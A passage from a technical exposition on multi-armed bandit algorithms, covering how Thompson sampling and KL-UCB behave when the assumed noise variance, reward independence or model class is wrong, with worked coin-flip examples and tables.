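The theorem describes a limit, so Fan and Glynn checked it in simulations. They ran KL-UCB with an assumed variance of 1 on two arms with normal rewards and means of 0.1 and 0. The true variance σ₀² ranged from 1 to 4 in steps of 0.5. For each setting, they estimated the probability that the algorithm plays the worse arm in at least 80% of rounds, then divided the logarithm of this probability by ln T. As T grew, this ratio approached −1/σ₀² in every setting, from −1 for a true variance of 1 to −0.25 for a true variance of 4.

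They also ran KL-UCB with the correct Bernoulli model on coins. The worse coin had a rate of 0.4, and the better one had a rate of 0.475, 0.5 or 0.525, over runs of 10,000, 5,000 and 3,400 rounds respectively. The theory predicts exponents of −1.26, −1.36 and −1.46, and the simulated tails approached these values. Coins have a lighter tail than normal rewards even when both models are correct, because a coin's average can't fall below 0, which limits how bad the better coin can look.

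None of these experiments used Thompson sampling. In their work on typical behaviour, Fan and Glynn simulated it on two arms with unit-variance normal rewards and a gap of 0.3. They ran each setting a million times for 2,000 rounds. Thompson sampling had very low or quite high regret more often than the comparable algorithm without random draws. Raising the assumed variance brought the distribution of regret closer to a bell curve, although some skew towards high regret remained.

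### How small is too small for coins?

Fan and Glynn's more general theorem for KL-UCB allows the real rewards to have a distribution with a different shape from the assumed one. Applying it to a Gaussian model of coin-flip rewards gives a simple test for the assumed variance σ². The calculations below are an illustration, not a published result.

Let the better coin have rate p and the worse one rate q. Suppose the better coin's early flips have an average of z, below q. The probability of n such flips is about exp(−n · kl(z, p)), and the learner then stays away for about exp(n(q − z)²/2σ²) rounds. For the wait to last the whole run, n must be about 2σ² ln T / (q − z)². The probability of such a start is then T^(−κ), where

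κ = 2σ² · kl(z, p) / (q − z)².

The most probable disaster has the smallest κ, so the tail exponent is the minimum of this expression over z from 0 to q. If κ is below 1, expected regret grows at least roughly as fast as T^(1−κ).

For the original coins, with p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, kl(z, p)/(q − z)² has its minimum of 3.43 at z ≈ 0.075, so κ = 6.86σ². With an assumed variance of 0.1, κ = 0.69 and regret grows like T^0.31. Ignoring constants, this growth exceeds the learner's ordinary logarithmic regret only after more than 100 million rounds, so the long-run failure may have little effect on a short experiment.

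The table gives κ for three pairs of coins. The last column shows the assumed variance at which κ equals 1.

| Success rates | Better coin's variance | κ at σ² = 1/4 | κ at σ² = 0.1 | κ at σ² = 0.01 | κ = 1 at σ² = |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.24 | 1.7 | 0.69 | 0.07 | 0.146 |
| 0.02 and 0.01 | 0.02 | 99 | 40 | 4.0 | 0.0025 |
| 0.99 and 0.98 | 0.01 | 2.4 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.104 |

#### Rare successes and rare failures

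Thompson sampling tolerates a surprisingly small assumed variance on the coins with rates of 0.02 and 0.01. With σ² = 0.01, about half the better coin's true variance, κ is still about 4 because the better coin's average can't fall below 0, which is only 0.01 below the worse coin's rate. Even if the better coin lands tails 1,000 times in a row, which has a probability of about 2 in a billion, a learner with this σ² returns to it within about 1,300 rounds on average.

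For these two coins, an assumed variance of 0.016 would bring the typical number of plays down to the optimum. This variance is safe for them because it gives κ = 6.3.

When failures are rare, even the correct variance is too small. Coins that land heads with probability 0.99 and 0.98 have variances of about 0.01 and 0.02. Suppose a learner with σ² = 0.01 and a very wide prior sees tails on its first flip of the better coin, which happens in 1% of runs. Its posterior for that coin has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A draw above 0.98 is then more than 9.8 standard deviations above the mean, and the first such draw takes more than 10²² rounds on average.

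If the first tail comes on the second or third flip instead, the average wait is still more than a million rounds. About 3% of million-round runs therefore get stuck almost from the start. Each of these runs has a regret close to 10,000, so together they add about 300 to the average regret. The formula for typical runs gives a regret of only 28.

These two pairs have similar variances but need very different values of σ². Variance measures the average size of deviations in both directions, but the σ² a learner needs depends on how far the best arm's early average can fall below its mean. That drop can be large for a coin that usually gives a reward of 1. A learner that uses an accurate estimate of the variance from past data as σ² can therefore still have regret that grows like a power of T.

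#### A variance that is safe for every coin

Pinsker's inequality gives a value of σ² that works without any knowledge of the rates. For coins it states that kl(z, p) is at least 2(p − z)², so

κ ≥ 4σ² · ((p − z)/(q − z))².

Since p is larger than q, the squared ratio is at least (p/q)², which is above 1. With σ² = 1/4, κ is therefore above 1 for every pair of coins with different rates. This σ² also works for any other rewards between 0 and 1, because no such reward is more spread out than a coin with the same mean.

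No smaller σ² is safe for every pair of coins. Pinsker's inequality is almost exact for rates near 0.5, so two coins with nearly equal rates there have κ close to 4σ². With σ² = 0.2, coins with rates of 0.51 and 0.5 have κ = 0.90 and regret that grows about like T^0.10, even though the original coins have κ = 1.4 at the same σ².

Playing the worse arm less often than the Lai–Robbins benchmark is another warning sign. Fan and Glynn prove that an algorithm can't typically do this if its regret grows more slowly than every power of T on every problem in a class. For the original coins the benchmark is 49 · ln T flips of B, but a learner that assumes σ² = 0.1 typically makes only 20 · ln T. The learner must therefore fail the regret condition on some pair of coins, and the original pair is one of them.

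#### What is proved for Thompson sampling

The half of this test that identifies harmful cases applies to Gaussian Thompson sampling. Fan and Glynn's change-of-measure argument and their formula for typical runs together imply that the tail of its regret distribution is at least as heavy as the tail given by κ, so its expected regret grows like a power of T if κ is below 1.

The test predicts logarithmic expected regret when κ is above 1, and a published proof confirms this for KL-UCB with σ² = 1/4. For Thompson sampling, Agrawal and Goyal's theorem covers σ² = 1. Their proof works because bad starts become rare faster than the waits after them grow. When κ is above 1, this also holds for smaller values of σ², if each wait is counted as over once a draw exceeds a threshold slightly above q. This sketch suggests that the test works for Thompson sampling too.

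An assumed variance of 1/4 is therefore a reasonable minimum for independent rewards between 0 and 1. Assuming σ² = 1 has the stronger proof for Thompson sampling but requires more exploration.

### Rewards that come in streaks

Every result so far assumes that an arm's successive rewards are independent. If they are positively correlated, the average of n rewards has a variance larger than σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of a single reward. A learner that assumes independence then becomes overconfident even if it uses the right σ².

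Fan and Glynn study normal rewards that follow a first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1),

Xₜ = α + β · Xₜ₋₁ + Wₜ,

where Wₜ is independent normal noise and β, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly each reward resembles the one before. The process for an arm moves forward only when the learner plays that arm. A bad spell therefore waits for the learner to return, unlike bad weather, which passes whether or not anyone is watching.

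Suppose both arms have the same β and the same variance, and KL-UCB knows the variance of a single reward exactly. The probability that it plays the worse arm in most rounds is then at least about

T^(−(1−β)/(1+β)).

For large n, correlation of this kind multiplies the variance of an average of n observations by about (1 + β)/(1 − β), so assuming independence has the same effect on the exponent as understating the variance by that factor. With β = 0.5 the factor is 3, and expected regret grows at least about as fast as T^0.67. Even β = 0.15 gives T^0.26.

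Fan and Glynn simulated this case with means of 0.1 and 0, a variance of 1 for each reward, and values of β from 0 to 0.9. The measured exponents came close to the formula, although the theorem gives only a lower bound on the probability.

Streaks in coin flips have the same effect. In another example, KL-UCB correctly models each single flip as Bernoulli, but the better coin's next result depends on its last one. In every row of the table, the better coin lands heads 80% of the time in the long run. The last two columns give the size of the tail exponent for a worse coin whose heads rate is 0.10 or 0.04 lower.

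| Heads after tails | Heads after heads | Exponent, gap 0.10 | Exponent, gap 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 1.34 | 1.13 |
| 70% | 82.5% | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 60% | 85% | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 87.5% | 0.58 | 0.49 |

The exponent is above 1 for independent flips, but fairly mild streaks bring it below 1 because they make a long run of tails at the start more likely. In the last row, each tail is followed by another tail half the time, instead of one time in five.

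The same theorem also shows how streaks affect the Gaussian learner. Suppose coin A still lands heads 60% of the time, but the chance of heads is 80% after heads and only 30% after tails. The probability that the first ten flips are all tails is now 1.6%, about 150 times as high as for independent flips. By a calculation like the earlier one, the exponent at σ² = 1/4 falls from 1.7 to 0.59, so regret grows about like T^0.41. At σ² = 1 the exponent is still 2.4. So σ² = 1/4, which is safe for every pair of independent coins, fails here, but σ² = 1 is large enough to handle this much dependence.

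For Thompson sampling, the calculation also requires the formula for typical runs to hold when rewards are dependent. Fan and Glynn proved it for independent rewards and say their argument can be adapted to dependent ones.

### When nobody knows how large the noise could be

For coins, the range of the rewards gives a safe value of σ². Without a known range or some other limit on the noise, no algorithm can both achieve logarithmic regret and protect against every possible reward distribution. Ashutosh, Kagrecha and colleagues (2020) prove this in *Bandit algorithms* for several broad classes of distributions, including bounded rewards with unknown bounds and rewards with tails no heavier than those of some normal distribution.

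Their theorem applies to consistent algorithms, which satisfy the Lai–Robbins condition that regret grows more slowly than every positive power of T on every problem in the class. On every problem with a worse arm, such an algorithm's regret divided by ln T tends to infinity. An algorithm with logarithmic regret on even one such problem must therefore violate the condition on some other problem in the class.

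The proof shows that a small change can make any arm the best one. Suppose an arm pays 0.5 on average. If it instead paid 1,000 with probability 0.001 and otherwise behaved as before, its mean would be about 1.5, but the KL divergence from the old arm to the new one would be only about 0.001. To rule out the new arm, a consistent algorithm must play the arm at least about 1,000 · ln T times in the long run. If the rare reward is a million with probability one in a million, it must play the arm at least about a million times ln T times. Repeating the argument with ever rarer and larger rewards shows that no multiple of ln T is enough.

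The theorem shows that the class contains a bad problem but doesn't identify it. Fan and Glynn point out that it also doesn't describe how an algorithm behaves on a particular set of arms, or what happens in a narrower class such as normal rewards. Their own result covers those cases by showing that, for normal rewards, an understated variance causes power-law regret for every pair of arms.

Ashutosh and colleagues note that practitioners often estimate the limits on the noise from small samples, so the estimates can easily be too low. They also construct algorithms that avoid such limits and are consistent over the broad classes, with regret that is in theory only slightly above logarithmic. *Reliable Scale-Free Bandits via Empirical Likelihood* (2026) proves that forced exploration can make the probability of very large regret fall faster than any polynomial rate.

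The impossibility theorem does not apply to rewards known to lie between 0 and 1, because its proof uses a rare, huge reward that would fall outside that range. A correct upper limit on rewards therefore allows a logarithmic guarantee even when the learner knows nothing else about their distribution, provided the rewards are independent.

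## Short experiments with nearly equal arms

When the assumed noise variance is too small, regret grows polynomially over very long runs with a fixed gap between the arms. Many experiments stop much sooner, while it is still unclear which arm is better. In these experiments, a slightly wrong noise variance changes the expected regret only slightly.

Suppose coin A lands heads 51% of the time and coin B 50%, and the experiment lasts 10,000 rounds. Even if the learner flips each coin 5,000 times, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of 0.01, the same size as the true gap. The worse coin then has the higher average about 16% of the time. A learner that always flips B has a regret of 100, and one that chooses at random has a regret of 50.

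The gap here is 1/√T for T = 10,000 rounds. Kalvit and Zeevi note that gaps of about this size are the hardest (*A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms*, 2021).

A long enough run would show which of these two coins is better. To study experiments in which the answer stays uncertain however long the run, theorists shrink the gap between the arms' means as the run gets longer. In a run of length T, arm k has mean m₀ + dₖ/√T, where m₀ is a common baseline and dₖ is a fixed number. For the two coins, m₀ is 0.5, d is 1 for A and 0 for B, and √T is 100.

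### From coin flips to a diffusion

We can divide the 10,000 rounds into 100 blocks of 100. Except near the start of the experiment, the learner's beliefs change little within a block, so its probability of flipping A is almost constant. If this probability is 0.7, the learner flips A about 70 times in the block, give or take 5. Seventy flips of A produce about 36 heads, give or take 4.

Luck in the rewards and luck in the learner's random draws both add up over the run, but only luck in the rewards matters in the limit. Luck in the draws changes the number of flips of A by about 50 at most, or 0.5% of the run. Luck in the rewards also changes the number of heads by about 50, but this is enough to mislead the learner, because 10,000 flips of A produce on average only 100 more heads than 10,000 flips of B.

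The central limit theorem explains why the shape of the reward distribution doesn't matter beyond its mean and variance. As T grows, a block can be a tiny fraction of the run and still contain many plays, so the total reward from those plays is close to normal, with a mean and variance that depend only on the mean and variance of a single reward.

To write down the limit, let t be the fraction of the run that has passed, from 0 to 1. Let σ² be the assumed variance, as before, and τₖ² the true variance of arm k. Two quantities describe each arm:

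- Uₖ(t) is the number of plays of arm k so far, divided by T.
- Zₖ(t) is the sum of the arm's rewards minus their true mean, divided by τₖ√T.

With a wide prior, the learner's posterior mean for arm k is m₀ plus (dₖ + τₖZₖ/Uₖ)/√T, and its posterior standard deviation is σ/√(T·Uₖ). The baseline m₀ and the factor 1/√T are the same for every arm, so they do not affect which draw is largest. The probability of playing arm k is therefore

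pₖ(U, Z) = the probability that arm k has the largest value of dₖ + τₖZₖ/Uₖ + σξₖ/√Uₖ,

where the ξₖ are independent standard normal draws. As T grows, the process approaches the solution of

dUₖ = pₖ(U, Z) dt

dZₖ = √pₖ(U, Z) dBₖ,

with U and Z starting at zero. Each Bₖ is an independent Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose change over a time h is normal with mean 0 and variance h. The equations define a diffusion, a continuous random process that this kind of noise drives. Regret divided by √T approaches the sum over arms of Uₖ(1) times the arm's scaled gap. For the two coins, the regret of a run is 100 times the share of flips that go to B.

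Fan and Glynn (2026), in *Diffusion Approximations for Thompson Sampling in the Small Gap Regime*, prove this convergence for any independent rewards whose tails are slightly lighter than finite variance requires. Kuang and Wager (2024), in *Weak Signal Asymptotics for Sequentially Randomized Experiments*, independently derive the same limit by a different proof, for a broad class of algorithms that includes Thompson sampling. They also give an equivalent description in which each arm has its own random path of rewards that advances only when the learner plays that arm.

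The formula for pₖ divides by Uₖ, which is zero at the start of the run. Fan and Glynn avoid dividing by zero either with a prior whose variance shrinks like 1/T or with a warm start, a very short opening period in which the learner plays every arm with fixed probabilities. Without one of these, the equations may have more than one solution.

### Different likelihoods, the same behaviour

The limit depends on the Gaussian learner's assumed variance σ², but not on the normal shape of its likelihood. Fan and Glynn prove that Thompson sampling with a likelihood from any one-parameter exponential family has the same limit as Gaussian Thompson sampling with the correct variance. Their theorem requires that the rewards come from that family, that the prior satisfies mild conditions, and that the run begins with a warm start.

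A Beta learner's posterior becomes nearly normal as data accumulate. After 5,000 flips of a coin with 2,500 heads, its belief about the probability of heads has a standard deviation of 0.0071. A Gaussian learner with σ² = 1/4 has the same standard deviation to four decimal places. With σ² = 1 the standard deviation is twice as large, so the common unit-variance version does not match the Beta learner even after many flips.

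A similar calculation suggests that using a likelihood from the wrong family has much the same effect as assuming the wrong variance. For large n, the posterior variance of the mean is about V/n, where V is the variance that the family assigns to a distribution with that mean. A Poisson distribution with mean 0.5 has variance 0.5, so a Poisson learner on these coins should behave like a Gaussian learner that assumes σ² = 0.5. Fan and Glynn's theorem does not cover this case.

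The result also covers a learner that uses no likelihood. In bootstrap sampling, the learner resamples each arm's past rewards with replacement, averages the resampled rewards and plays the arm with the highest average. After 5,000 flips, half of them heads, this average also has a standard deviation of 0.0071 across resamples. The resampling replaces the draw from the posterior and automatically reflects the actual noise in the rewards.

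Updating in batches also leaves the limit unchanged, if each batch's share of the run shrinks to zero as the run gets longer. Fan and Glynn caution that these results don't directly give worst-case regret guarantees, which must hold for gaps of every size.

### Why a wrong variance does gradual damage

If the shape of the rewards does not matter, the noise model can be wrong only in assuming a variance σ² that differs from the true variances τₖ². By Fan and Glynn's Proposition 2, the limit of expected regret divided by √T is a continuous function of the true variances when the assumed one stays fixed. A slightly wrong variance therefore changes expected regret only slightly. The proposition does not quantify the effect of a large error.

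A simplified calculation illustrates the continuity. Suppose the learner has flipped each of the two coins 2,500 times. The gap between the observed averages varies because of the true noise, and the gap between the learner's draws varies further because of the assumed noise. Averaged over both, the probability that the learner flips A next is

Φ( 0.01 / √(2(σ² + τ²)/2,500) ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and τ² is about 1/4.

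| Assumed variance σ² | Probability of flipping the better coin |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 |
| 1/4 (correct) | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.72 |

The table applies to a learner that has flipped both coins equally often. A learner with a small σ² is more likely to have neglected one of them after a few bad results, so the table does not show that a smaller σ² is better.

Here too, the effect of streaks in the rewards grows gradually with their strength. Fan and Glynn extend the limit to correlated rewards from arms whose state changes only when they are played. The true variance in the equations is then the long-run variance, which measures how much averages over many plays fluctuate. Streaks that triple the variance of these averages have the same effect as tripling the noise variance.

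These results do not contradict the sharp failures over long horizons, because the regret of a bad run relative to a typical one differs between the two limits. With a fixed gap, a typical run has regret proportional to ln T, while a run stuck on the worse arm has regret proportional to T. For coins with rates of 0.6 and 0.5 and σ² = 1/4, these are about 70 and 100,000 after a million rounds. If one run in a thousand got stuck, the average regret would more than double.

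With a gap of 1/√T, typical regret and the largest possible regret both grow like √T. For the coins with rates of 0.51 and 0.50, choosing B in all 10,000 rounds gives a regret of 100, only twice the expected regret of choosing at random. Bad runs are also common here, so they already account for a large part of the average regret. A small error in σ² makes them slightly more or less frequent, which changes the average only slightly.

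The same coins move from the short-experiment setting to the long-run setting if the experiment runs long enough. With σ² = 1/4, the long-run formula predicts 5,000 · ln T flips of B. This is more than half of all rounds until T reaches about 117,000, so the formula doesn't apply to a 10,000-round experiment.

### How prior width affects regret

A prior with a fixed width, such as a standard deviation of 1, has almost no influence in this limit because it is far wider than the gaps the learner must detect, but a prior as narrow as the gaps still has an influence at the end of the run. Kuang and Wager compare the two by giving the prior a variance of 1/(cT). A larger c makes the prior narrower, and c = 0 represents a prior too wide to influence the limit.

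For 10,000 rounds, c = 1 gives a prior standard deviation of 0.01. With σ² = 1/4, this prior counts as much as 2,500 flips of each coin. It performs poorly when the gap between the coins is larger than expected, though it may seem sensible to an experimenter who thinks they are nearly equal.

Kuang and Wager prove that with any c above zero, regret divided by √T does not fall to zero as the scaled gap grows. The best algorithms can make it fall roughly in inverse proportion to that gap. The table gives a rough illustration for a prior centered on coin B's rate of 0.5. Its figures rest on two simplifications: the observed averages equal the true rates, and the learner flips both coins equally often until it would pick A 98% of the time.

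| Gap | Flips of B, narrow prior | Loss | Flips of B, wide prior | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 815 | 82 | 200 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 380 | 76 | 50 | 10 |

Doubling the gap halves the loss with the wide prior but barely reduces it with the narrow one. With the wide prior, the number of flips needed to tell the coins apart falls like 1/gap², while the loss per flip grows in proportion to the gap, so the total loss falls like 1/gap. The narrow prior puts most of its weight on the coins being nearly equal, and the number of flips needed to outweigh it falls only like 1/gap, which the higher loss per flip cancels.

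Kuang and Wager also computed the limiting regret numerically for two arms, using ten values of c from 0 to 1. At every gap they plotted, a smaller c gave lower regret. They conclude that even an experimenter who knows the gap's approximate size may do best to leave that knowledge out of the prior. This advice applies to two arms. When there are many arms and most are bad, an informative prior can still help a learner skip most of the bad ones.

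For c = 0, regret provably falls almost as fast as 1/gap when the scaled gap is large. The proof covers almost every run but not the expected regret, because a rare run can have regret proportional to the gap.

### Early swings and lopsided runs

A wide prior lets the learner react quickly to its first results, including misleading ones. Kuang and Wager simulated the limiting process 100,000 times for each of several gaps. With c = 0, the distribution of Thompson sampling's regret had two peaks for every gap. Most runs had fairly low regret, but in a second group the learner settled on the worse arm almost immediately and barely tried the better one. For the coins with rates of 0.51 and 0.50, this second group is the runs with a regret near 100.

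A simpler problem, in which one arm's mean is unknown and the other's is known exactly, helps explain these swings. In the limit, the probability of playing the unknown arm comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 during any opening fraction of the run, however short. This happens with probability 1, even if the unknown arm is far better or far worse, because noise dominates the average reward very early in the run and the limit has infinitely many plays in that period. A real experiment has only finitely many early rounds, so its swings are less extreme.

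The same instability occurs when the arms are identical. Kalvit and Zeevi simulated 20,000 experiments, each with 10,000 flips of two identical coins. With Beta beliefs, Thompson sampling gave one coin anywhere from almost none to almost all of the flips. The split also varied widely with Gaussian beliefs. UCB, which scores each arm much as Gaussian KL-UCB does and makes no random draws, divided the flips almost evenly in most runs.

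Han (2026), in *Thompson sampling: Precise arm-pull dynamics and adaptive inference*, proves that the split of pulls among arms tied for best stays random however long the run lasts. The distribution of their shares depends only on how many arms tie. The result covers Gaussian Thompson sampling with the correct variance and any noise distribution with finite variance. Han leaves open how to extend the analysis to Thompson sampling designed for Bernoulli rewards.

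An uneven split between tied arms doesn't reduce the reward, but *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026) points out that it matters to anyone who later uses the data to estimate the arms' means. An arm with bad early luck gets fewer plays, so its low average often goes uncorrected. For two tied arms, Han's simulations put the middle 95% of errors in an arm's average between −2.57 and +1.90 standard errors. A normal distribution would give −1.96 to +1.96, so ordinary confidence intervals miss the true mean too often.

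### What the limit leaves out

Kuang and Wager do not establish how quickly a real experiment approaches the diffusion, so the theory gives no error margin for 10,000 rounds. The approximation should be good for coins near 0.5, because the total of a few dozen flips is nearly normally distributed. It should be much worse for advertisements with click rates of 0.1% and 0.15%, which produce about 10 to 15 clicks in 10,000 rounds. An assumed variance of 1/4 is more than 150 times too large for those rates, and continuity does not usefully limit the effect of an error that large.

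Without a warm start, a bootstrap learner can abandon a coin after one flip. If that flip lands tails, every resample of the coin's rewards averages 0. Once the other coin has several heads, its resampled average is almost always higher, and the learner may never return to the first coin. A short period of forced play makes this very unlikely. The theorem assumes such a period, so it does not show that bootstrap sampling is safe without one.

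The theory also requires the probability of playing each arm to vary continuously with the data. Thompson sampling meets this condition because it chooses at random, but UCB does not because its choice jumps from one arm to another when their scores cross. Kalvit and Zeevi derive a separate diffusion limit for UCB with two arms.

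## Model classes that cannot match the mean rewards

A learner with the wrong noise variance still estimates an arm's mean correctly if it plays the arm often enough. The model classes in this section, unlike the Laplace learner's, exclude the true means, so the learner cannot recover them. With more data, its posterior concentrates on one wrong model or moves back and forth between several. The regret depends on which arms are optimal under those models, so even a small error in the means can cause linear regret, while a large one can be harmless.

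### Two arms and two wrong models

Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, classify all the possible behaviors of Thompson sampling in the smallest problem of this kind. The learner has two arms and two candidate models, neither of which is true. In each round, it draws a model from its posterior and plays the arm with the higher mean reward under that model.

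Suppose model 1 predicts a mean of 1 for arm 1 and 0 for arm 2, and model 2 predicts the reverse. Both assume normal noise with variance 1. The learner is therefore uncertain only about which arm has mean 1 and which has mean 0.

Let π be the posterior probability of model 1, and let S = ln(π/(1 − π)) be its log-odds. After each reward, Bayes' rule adds to S the log of how much more probable model 1 made that reward than model 2 did. For a reward r from arm 1, this is

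r²/2 − (r − 1)²/2 = r − 0.5.

The predictions are swapped for arm 2, so the change after a reward r from that arm is 0.5 − r. A reward above 0.5 from either arm is therefore evidence for the model in which that arm is best, and a reward below 0.5 is evidence against it.

The drift of an arm is the average change in S when the learner plays it. If the true means are μ₁ and μ₂, the drifts are D₁ = μ₁ − 0.5 and D₂ = 0.5 − μ₂. For any two unit-variance models that predict aᵢ and bᵢ for arm i, the formula is

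Dᵢ = (aᵢ − bᵢ) · (2μᵢ − aᵢ − bᵢ) / 2.

Dᵢ is the KL divergence of model 2 from the truth on arm i minus that of model 1, so it is positive when model 1 fits the arm better. The learner in the example plays arm 1 with probability π, so the expected change in S over one round is π · D₁ + (1 − π) · D₂.

The table lists the possible regimes. In every row except the first, model 1 recommends arm 1 and model 2 recommends arm 2. "The gap" is the difference between the true means.

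| Regime | Condition | Limit of the belief | Average regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | both models recommend the same arm | the model that fits that arm better | 0 or the gap |
| Uniform dominance | D₁ and D₂ have the same sign | the model that fits both arms better | 0 or the gap |
| Self-confirming | D₁ > 0 > D₂ | either model, by chance | 0 in some runs, the gap in others |
| Self-defeating | D₁ < 0 < D₂ | none | the gap times the worse arm's share of plays |

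When both models recommend the same arm, the learner never plays the other one. Suppose the models predict mean rewards of (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.2) for arms 1 and 2, and the true means are (0.4, 0.5). Data from arm 1 favour the second model, but both models recommend arm 1, so the learner loses 0.1 in expected reward every round. If the two models instead fit arm 1 equally well, the log-odds between them have no drift. At any late round, the posterior then puts nearly all its weight on one model, with equal chances for each, and that weight can later move to the other model without changing which arm the learner plays.

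Under uniform dominance, one model fits better whichever arm the learner plays, but that model can still recommend the worse arm. With predictions of (1, 0) and (0, 1), the better-fitting model recommends the better arm. If the true means are 0.7 and 0.3, for example, model 1 fits both arms better and recommends arm 1. But suppose the models predict (0.5, 0.4) and (0, 0.1), while the true means are 0.5 and 0.6. The first model is closer on both arms, so the learner becomes certain of it and plays arm 1, whose mean reward is 0.1 lower. Dai and colleagues' table for two arms gives zero regret for uniform dominance, which is right only when the better-fitting model recommends the better arm. Their formula for larger model classes includes the possible loss.

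### Beliefs that never settle

If the true means are 0.4 and 0.2, the drifts are −0.1 for arm 1 and +0.3 for arm 2, which is the self-defeating regime.

When the learner believes model 1, it plays arm 1 and expects an average reward of 1. It gets 0.4 on average, which is closer to model 2's prediction of 0, so its belief moves towards model 2. When it believes model 2, it plays arm 2, gets 0.2 on average instead of 1, and moves back towards model 1. The belief π keeps fluctuating in any single run, but Dai and colleagues prove that its distribution converges from any starting point to a fixed distribution spread over the whole range between 0 and 1.

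A short calculation gives the long-run share of plays. The log-odds do not run off in either direction, so their average change per round must be zero. If the learner plays arm 1 in a share α of the rounds,

−0.1 · α + 0.3 · (1 − α) = 0,

which gives α = 0.75. The learner plays the worse arm in a quarter of all rounds and loses 0.2 each time, for an average regret of 0.05 per round. Over a million rounds it loses 50,000, half as much as a learner that chooses at random.

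The belief often moves far from 0.75. Dai and colleagues' detailed results are for normal rewards, but the classification depends on the signs of the drifts, which depend only on the mean rewards. Two coins with rates of 0.4 and 0.2 therefore have the same drifts, and each flip moves the log-odds up or down by exactly 0.5. A direct calculation for these coins (an illustration, not a published result) shows that π is above 0.9 in about 30% of rounds, when the learner seems to have almost finished learning, and below 0.5 in about 10%.

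More exploration does not help in this example. Assuming a variance of σ² divides both drifts by σ², so the balance stays at 75%. A larger σ² protects a learner with separate Gaussian beliefs from getting stuck, but here it only slows the swings. A greedy learner, which plays arm 1 whenever π is above 0.5, also ends up at 75%, because its log-odds fall on one side of zero and rise on the other. Dai and colleagues note that other rules for choosing arms from a posterior change the distribution of beliefs but not the drifts.

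### Locking onto one arm

Now suppose the true means are 0.8 and 0.7. Both are above 0.5, so each arm's rewards support the model under which that arm is best. The drifts are +0.3 and −0.2, so this is the self-confirming regime. Dai and colleagues prove that the learner becomes certain of one model and, from some round on, plays only that model's arm. If that is arm 2, the learner loses an average of 0.1 in reward per round.

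The expected change in the log-odds is zero when 0.3 · π = 0.2 · (1 − π), which gives π = 0.4. This balance point is unstable because the belief tends to rise towards 1 above it and fall towards 0 below it. An appendix to the paper gives 0.4 as the probability of settling on arm 1, but the proof of the main theorem shows that 0.4 is only the balance point. The actual probability depends on the prior and is given by the function u(S) whose expected value after one more round equals its current value, and which goes to 0 and 1 at the two extremes.

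For coins with rates of 0.8 and 0.7, one can calculate this function exactly.

| Starting probability of model 1 | Chance of settling on the better coin |
|---|---|
| 12% | 10% |
| 38% | 49% |
| 50% | 68% |
| 62% | 83% |
| 88% | 99% |

With an even prior, the learner ends up on the worse coin in about a third of runs. Its regret averages 0.032 per round over all runs, but each run eventually loses either nothing or 0.1 per round. A much larger assumed variance would make each step smaller, so early luck would matter less and the outcome would depend mostly on which side of 0.4 the learner started. This would help a learner with an even prior, but one that started at 0.3 would almost always end up on the worse coin.

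Dai and colleagues also simulated each regime 300 times for 500 rounds. In both the self-confirming and self-defeating simulations, one model predicts mean rewards of (1, −1) for the two arms and the other predicts (−1, 1). In the self-confirming case, the true means were 0.6 and 0.2, and the beliefs went to 0 or 1. In the self-defeating case, the true means were −0.2 and −0.6, and the beliefs kept oscillating while average regret stayed positive.

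### Separate beliefs about each arm

A learner with independent Gaussian beliefs would find the better arm in both examples. Its class contains every pair of means, including (0.4, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.7), and a reward from one arm does not change its belief about the other.

In the two-model class, by contrast, every good result on arm 2 is evidence that arm 1 is worthless. Suppose the learner with true means of 0.8 and 0.7 starts from an even belief and plays arm 2 for 50 rounds. Its log-odds for the model that favors arm 1 fall by 10 on average, which leaves about a 1 in 22,000 chance of trying arm 1 in the next round. The chance keeps shrinking exponentially, so the learner tries arm 1 only finitely often. An independent Gaussian belief about an arm doesn't narrow while the arm is neglected, so a learner with such beliefs always tries the arm again.

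The simpler class can still do well in a short experiment. For true means of 0.4 and 0.2, the long-run formula for the unit-variance Gaussian learner gives a regret of 10 · ln T, or about 69 after 1,000 rounds, while the learner with two wrong models has a regret of about 50. After 10,000 rounds, the figures are about 92 for the Gaussian learner and 500 for the other. After a million, they are about 138 and 50,000.

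Someone who knew the true means of both arms could compute the drifts and predict the regime, but would also know which arm to play. For two arms, the classification is therefore more useful for explaining strange behaviour than for preventing it. It is more practical when past data cover some of the actions well enough to compare the models on those actions.

### Berk–Nash equilibrium and endless cycles

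Economists studied this problem before bandit researchers did, in work on firms and consumers who learn with wrong models. Esponda and Pouzo (2016) defined a Berk–Nash equilibrium as an action and a belief such that the action is the best one under the belief, and the belief gives weight only to the models that best fit the data the action produces. The name combines Nash equilibrium with Berk's theorem on where a posterior concentrates when every model is wrong.

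With true means of 0.8 and 0.7, the learner is in equilibrium if it plays arm 1 and believes model 1, or if it plays arm 2 and believes model 2. The belief can be wrong even about the arm that the learner always plays. Model 1 predicts a mean of 1 for arm 1 rather than the true 0.8, but it only has to fit that arm's rewards better than model 2 does. Dai and colleagues show that the two possible limits of Thompson sampling in this regime are exactly these equilibria, and they give the probability of reaching each one.

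With true means of 0.4 and 0.2, the learner cannot always play the same arm in equilibrium, because data from arm 1 better fit model 2, which recommends arm 2, and data from arm 2 better fit model 1, which recommends arm 1. In one equilibrium, the learner chooses randomly. It assigns probability 0.5 to each model, which makes it indifferent between the arms, and plays arm 1 in 75% of rounds. Thompson sampling also plays arm 1 in 75% of rounds, but its belief never converges. Dai and colleagues therefore describe the long-run outcome as a distribution over beliefs.

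Economists already knew that endless cycles were possible. Nyarko showed in 1991 that a monopolist with a wrong model of demand can switch its price back and forth forever. Dai and colleagues give general conditions for such cycles under Thompson sampling and apply them to a monopolist who sets prices.

True demand at price p is w − b · p plus noise with variance 1. The seller wrongly believes that the slope is c instead of b, and considers a high intercept H and a low one L. The price that maximises revenue is H/(2c) under the high intercept and L/(2c) under the low one. In each period, the seller draws an intercept from its posterior and charges the matching price. The drift towards the high-intercept model at price p is

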